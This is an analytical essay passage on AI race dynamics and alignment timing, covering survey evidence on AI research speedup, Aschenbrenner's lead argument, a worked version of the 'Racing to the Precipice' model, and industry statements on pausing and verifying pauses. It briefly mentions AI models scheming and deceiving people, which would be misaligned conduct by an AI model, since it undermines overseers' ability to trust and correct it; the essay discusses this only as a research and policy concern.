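Surveys are the easiest way to measure how much AI helps people, but respondents are bad at estimating this. METR (2026) reviewed a survey used in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, and the questions were coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The informal reports of a twelvefold gain deserve similar caution, even though they roughly match Cotra's estimate.

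Comparing teams' survey answers might still be useful even if the absolute numbers aren't. If everybody exaggerates by about the same factor, the ratio between the safety and capabilities teams' speedups is still roughly accurate, and that ratio determines the order in the simple model. But a safety researcher might feel ten times as productive while running experiments that don't bear on the hard questions, and a survey wouldn't reveal that. Chan and colleagues note that time saved by AI could also go to capabilities, so a company would have to record how its researchers use that time.

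### Whether intelligence is what alignment lacks

In the speed-up model, alignment is a quantity of research that more or better researchers would finish sooner. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, disputes this. It criticises what it calls the "big" version of the case for automated alignment research, which assumes that AI capability is what limits progress in alignment. On that assumption, alignment research becomes more productive as AI becomes more dangerous, and some forecasters expect most of it to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues that the main barriers are structural, and that useful automation depends on building institutional capacity.

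An agent might find signs of scheming in a model a week before the model's release, but that helps only if someone has the authority to delay the release. Agents also need chips that nobody else can take, and tests that people have built in advance, like the benchmarks that Chen's agents used. OpenAI's Superalignment team had two of the best-known researchers in the field and still couldn't get enough chips, and cleverer researchers wouldn't have solved that problem.

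If this is right, a company that waits for better AI before it prepares will waste much of the critical period. Writing a rule for who can stop a training run, or agreeing on access for outside evaluators, could easily take longer than six months, and people can start on both today.

Capability matters too, because the models of 2023 couldn't have run the experiments of 2026 in even the best-designed institution. But institutions can also slow capabilities research, which faster alignment research can't do. In the simple model, halving the speed of capabilities research helps alignment finish first as much as doubling the speed of alignment research does.

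## Whether being ahead of rivals buys time for safety

A developer could slow its capabilities research to help alignment catch up, but a rival might then overtake it. If its lead were long enough, it could slow down and still be in front, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". People who want AI researchers soon often rely on this argument, because they hope that building them early will create the lead.

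### Aschenbrenner's two years

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, made an early and influential version of the argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he describes an "intelligence explosion", in which automated AI researchers rapidly produce superintelligence. He thinks developers may have to slow down partway through, for example by taking six months to get better evidence that their systems are safe, or by moving a large share of their chips to alignment. Developers with a healthy lead could use part of it to do this.

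Aschenbrenner contrasts a two-year lead with a two-month lead. A six-month delay would leave a country with the two-year lead still eighteen months ahead, but would put one with the two-month lead four months behind. He expects that a country with only a two-month lead would race through the intelligence explosion without slowing down.

Aschenbrenner is writing about the lead that the United States and its allies have over China. He considers a safety treaty fanciful, because any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign one would also see that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind for good. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their nuclear arsenals because each still had thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating and building a few more. If neither side had had any warheads, the first to cheat would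 have gained an enormous advantage, and he thinks AI is closer to that case. He wants the United States to get so far ahead that China accepts safety rules in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference.

But Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead of a year or more could be militarily decisive, perhaps even allowing the leader to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces. A government that believed this about its rival would have strong reasons to steal the rival's technology, sabotage its data centres or start a crash programme. Aschenbrenner expects strong incentives to strike first. A longer lead gives the leader more time for safety work, but it also frightens the country behind, which may act before that work is done.

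### The lead since 2024

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts, found that by May 2026 most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on track. But most of the political arrangements he hoped would make this progress safe were not in place. The AI labs hadn't merged, democracies hadn't formed a coordinated coalition, and the United States had loosened its controls on chip exports. Some of his deadlines run to 2027 or beyond, so this could change.

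Aschenbrenner also warned that China could steal the lead. He thought somebody could explain the key ideas behind a frontier model in an hour-long phone call, and that a thief with a copy of an automated AI researcher could start their own intelligence explosion. Security was still poor in July 2026, when the start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts. In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) argues that racing towards a superhuman automated researcher makes no sense until companies can keep out state hackers, because its theft would leave them "with no lead to burn on safety".

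Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, takes a similar view in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He says that companies should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If China stole a model during the intelligence explosion, American companies could no longer slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to build AI researchers early to gain time, because a rival that stole one would catch up and then use it to go faster.

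Even without theft, it isn't obvious how much time a lead provides. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a lead in AI covers, how large it is, and how long it lasts. It also matters who is ahead of whom. Suppose American companies are a year ahead of China but within a month of one another. A company that paused alone could stop for only a month before another American company passed it, but if they all paused together, they could stop for a year before China caught up. The national lead does little for safety unless the companies slow down together, which they won't do while racing each other.

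Automated research doesn't necessarily lengthen the lead either. If company A is six months ahead of company B, and research becomes twice as fast for each company once its AI reaches a certain level, A will spend six months moving at double speed while B moves at the old speed, so the gap in ability will double. B will then get the same boost and follow A's path, still six months behind. A can therefore pause for only six months before B catches up, even if its AI researchers make better use of that time than people could.

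### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model of how a lead affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winning team chose safety level *s*, its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

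How much risk a team will accept depends on how much it minds losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity (*e*). A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap of Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. If it chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ, and the chance of success it would then have is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up will therefore leave the leader alone as long as

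*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, or equivalently *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader's safety is thus the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose 0.5, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning would be worth nearly 0.3 to the runner-up, while letting the leader win would be worth 0.25, so it would lower its safety enough to win. When the leader chooses 0.4, both options are worth 0.2, so the runner-up gains nothing by doing this. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises to 80%.

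Armstrong and colleagues also give a formula for the average risk when the teams' capabilities are random. These are the results if capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1:

| Number of teams | Average gap between the top two | Risk of disaster, enmity 0.5 | Risk of disaster, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 42% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 53% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 67% | 83% |

With more teams in the race, somebody is more likely to be close behind the leader.

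### Which assumptions matter

The numbers depend heavily on how much speed a team gains by skipping precautions. If skill matters far more than risk-taking, the gaps between teams are larger than anything a team can gain by being reckless, and the race is fairly safe. If skill hardly matters, the teams take almost no precautions. Real precautions vary a lot in how much they slow a team down. A leader could probably use monitoring like OpenAI's and stay ahead, but it could lose the race by waiting six months for a safety assessment.

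The risk also depends on what the teams know about each other, and it is lowest when nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. With two teams and enmity of 1, it is then 50% instead of 67%, because no team can see a rival just behind it and cut corners in response. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk if skill matters enough. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. AI companies publish benchmark scores for their new models, so their situation is closer to the case where everyone knows how capable each team is, although they keep some of their best models to themselves.

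The model also assumes that every team understands the danger. A company that wrongly believes its AI will be safe has no reason to hold back at Δ/*e*, and the leader may have to cut its own precautions further to stay ahead.

The model's biggest omission for alignment is the need for research. In the model, any team willing to go slowly enough can have perfect safety, but nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe at any speed. A real leader has to spend its time looking for a method it may not find. The model also leaves out when dangerous AI arrives. If all the teams became equally more capable, the gaps between them and the risk would stay the same in the model, but in reality everyone would reach dangerous AI sooner, with less alignment research done.

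Some omissions make the model too gloomy. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, a reader suggests adding a government regulator, which could presumably set a minimum level of safety. Another comment points out that developers need some kinds of safety for their systems to work well in the real world, so not every precaution slows them down.

### When a careful company joins the race

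Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.8, its rival has 0.6 and enmity is 0.5. The leader's safety is 0.4, as before. A third company thinks both are reckless, enters the race to do better and reaches a capability of 0.75. The leader is now only 0.05 ahead, so its safety falls to 0.1 and the risk of disaster rises from 60% to 90%.

If the newcomer works harder and reaches 0.9, it leads by only 0.1, so its safety is 0.2 and the risk is 80%, still higher than if it had stayed out. Its arrival reduces the risk only if its capability exceeds 1.0, because its lead over the old leader must be larger than the old leader's lead over its rival was.

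The newcomer's good intentions would help if it were in second place, but not if it led. Every leader in this model already wants to be as safe as possible, and the threat from the teams behind it determines how safe it can be. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but the calculation also works when enmities differ. If the newcomer at 0.75 barely minds losing and has an enmity of 0.1, the leader can choose any safety level up to 0.5 without provoking the newcomer. The old rival at 0.6 still limits the leader to 0.4, so the newcomer has done no harm.

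A larger lead can therefore improve safety, but a careful company may erase that lead by entering the race to win it. Its entry becomes more dangerous the more strongly it believes that nobody else can be trusted to come first.

### Whether careful entrants have quickened the real race

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly as a counterweight to Google, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI to start a company that would put more emphasis on safety. Both companies now compete for the lead in AI.

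Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "being ahead also accelerates the field". But he believes Anthropic can still make AI safer overall than it would be if the company didn't exist, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Other developers can copy its published safety methods, and competition for staff gives them a reason to. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

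Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead a race to the top on safety, and that this induces others to join both races. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff because even Anthropic's safety standards are "woefully inadequate". He also points out that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees in a footnote that this works to some extent, but less powerfully.

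Anthropic's commercial success makes the criticism harder to dismiss. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes the company as winning the race in September 2026. It had made a profit for two consecutive quarters, was preparing to go public and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. The acceleration that METR found also suggests that the company wasn't using its position to slow down. OpenAI aims to stay at the frontier, which is presumably harder when Anthropic is pushing it forward.

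We can't tell from this how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic. Google and OpenAI would have competed anyway, and many of Anthropic's researchers would probably have worked for one of them. Still, a third strong competitor very likely made the race faster. Amodei in effect replies that the improvement in everyone's safety practices was worth the acceleration, but that improvement is even harder to measure.

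### Pausing if the others do

In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that a single company could stop immediately, but that this would mainly "change who the front-runner is" and would not start the wider public deliberation that Anthropic thinks is missing. Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it.

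The race model supports Anthropic's view of a lone pause only if the leader has several close rivals. If three companies have capabilities of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.7, and enmity is 0.5, the leader's departure leaves the gap at the front at 0.05, and the new leader is no safer than the old one. If the third company's capability is 0.4 instead, the departure widens the gap from 0.05 to 0.35, and the winner's safety rises from 0.1 to 0.7. Several companies had models of similar strength in 2026, so Anthropic was probably right about its own case. A company with only one close rival couldn't justify itself with the same argument.

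Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attaches fewer conditions to slowing down. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common "until shared safety bars are established". *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes this as a sign of growing agreement within the industry. Pachocki also says that OpenAI will hold off on further scaling unilaterally if it needs to. However, its pauses in 2026 were to repair its safeguards.

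A week later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve capabilities more slowly. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers could learn little from them about the real risks. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes today's models are far more informative, and that another year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. According to Karpf, both Altman and Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, responded favourably.

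Amodei uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make each model safe, with outsiders confirming that companies have done so, while training and technical progress continue. In November he went further and called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". This is in tension with Anthropic's statement in June that it would expect to slow down or pause if others verifiably did so. The two statements are consistent if Anthropic would now choose to slow down rather than pause, but its offer to pause looks weaker than it did.

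Critics doubt that these conditions will ever be met. A commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (roughly, "We mustn't let Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes scare us", 2026), accuses Pachocki of arguing both that OpenAI must be the fastest and that everyone should slow down. It predicts that only the first will happen. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf notes that Amodei is very concerned about the risks but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. He concludes that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself.

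They are right that a conditional offer requires nothing of a company until somebody meets the condition, but the offer still has some value. Companies that would all stop if the others did are in a stag hunt, like Carlsmith's two countries, and they lack a trustworthy way to stop together. A company that means its offer should be willing to say which rivals have to stop, what evidence would satisfy it, and how long it would then wait. Anthropic has promised research on how to verify a slowdown, but it hasn't answered these questions.

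### Checking that everyone has stopped

Anthropic's condition is hard to meet because well-funded developers in several countries would have to agree to stop under the same circumstances, and each would need to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to settle what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and use chips that have many other purposes. A developer that secretly carried on could take the lead. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, as evidence that countries can verify limits on a dangerous technology, but says that such verification systems took decades to build and that "we don't have that long".

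In the race model, information about rivals makes teams less safe, because they use it only to decide how much risk to take. Yet no company will join a conditional pause without information about its rivals. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust and agreements. Greater openness is therefore most useful alongside an agreement to slow down, and could do harm if companies use it only to see who is catching up.

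The prospects for coordination are best among American companies. Amodei wants each frontier developer to give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access employees have, so they can check whether it is keeping its commitments. Anthropic promised in September to do this unilaterally and had begun by November. Amodei says a White House accord on superintelligence has since advocated similar steps for the whole industry. He also wants laws that limit the speed of AI development and prevent full recursive self-improvement. Some forms of coordination between companies raise legal problems, so they would need the government's support.

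Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who finds that a company has broken a voluntary promise can tell the public, if the company's terms allow it, but can't make the company stop. That is a good objection to relying on evaluators alone, but evaluators backed by law could give each American company decent evidence that the others were complying.

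China is much harder to include. Amodei welcomes an AI incident hotline that the White House agreed with Beijing in September. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. A hotline might stop an accident from becoming a crisis, and it gives officials some practice talking to one another, but it doesn't let either country find out whether the other is training a more powerful model.

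The tools that Fist and colleagues describe for this are still immature. In *Import AI 473* (2026), Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's June essay, summarises a strategy from the research organisation RAND in which the United States would invest now in technology to verify possible agreements, so that it could still make them later.

China might also not want an agreement. The commentary in Huxiu argues that a country which slows down while it is behind will never catch up, and that international coordination, outside audits and mandatory standards would entrench the leaders' position in law. It recommends that China keep to its own pace. This is one commentator's view, not government policy, but it is a natural response to the American plan. A pause that keeps every country in its current position is much more attractive to the country in front, so the United States would probably have to offer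 China something in return, as Aschenbrenner expected.

Amodei's answer for now is to use the lead the United States already has. According to Mowshowitz, he argues that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and supports three bills that would help restrain China in other ways. This is close to Aschenbrenner's plan, except that Amodei wants American companies to start using the lead now. If "at or near the frontier" covers only American developers, they could meet Anthropic's condition without China, and a law could require them all to slow down at once. Their pause could safely last only until Chinese developers had nearly caught up, and it would be shorter if somebody stole the models.
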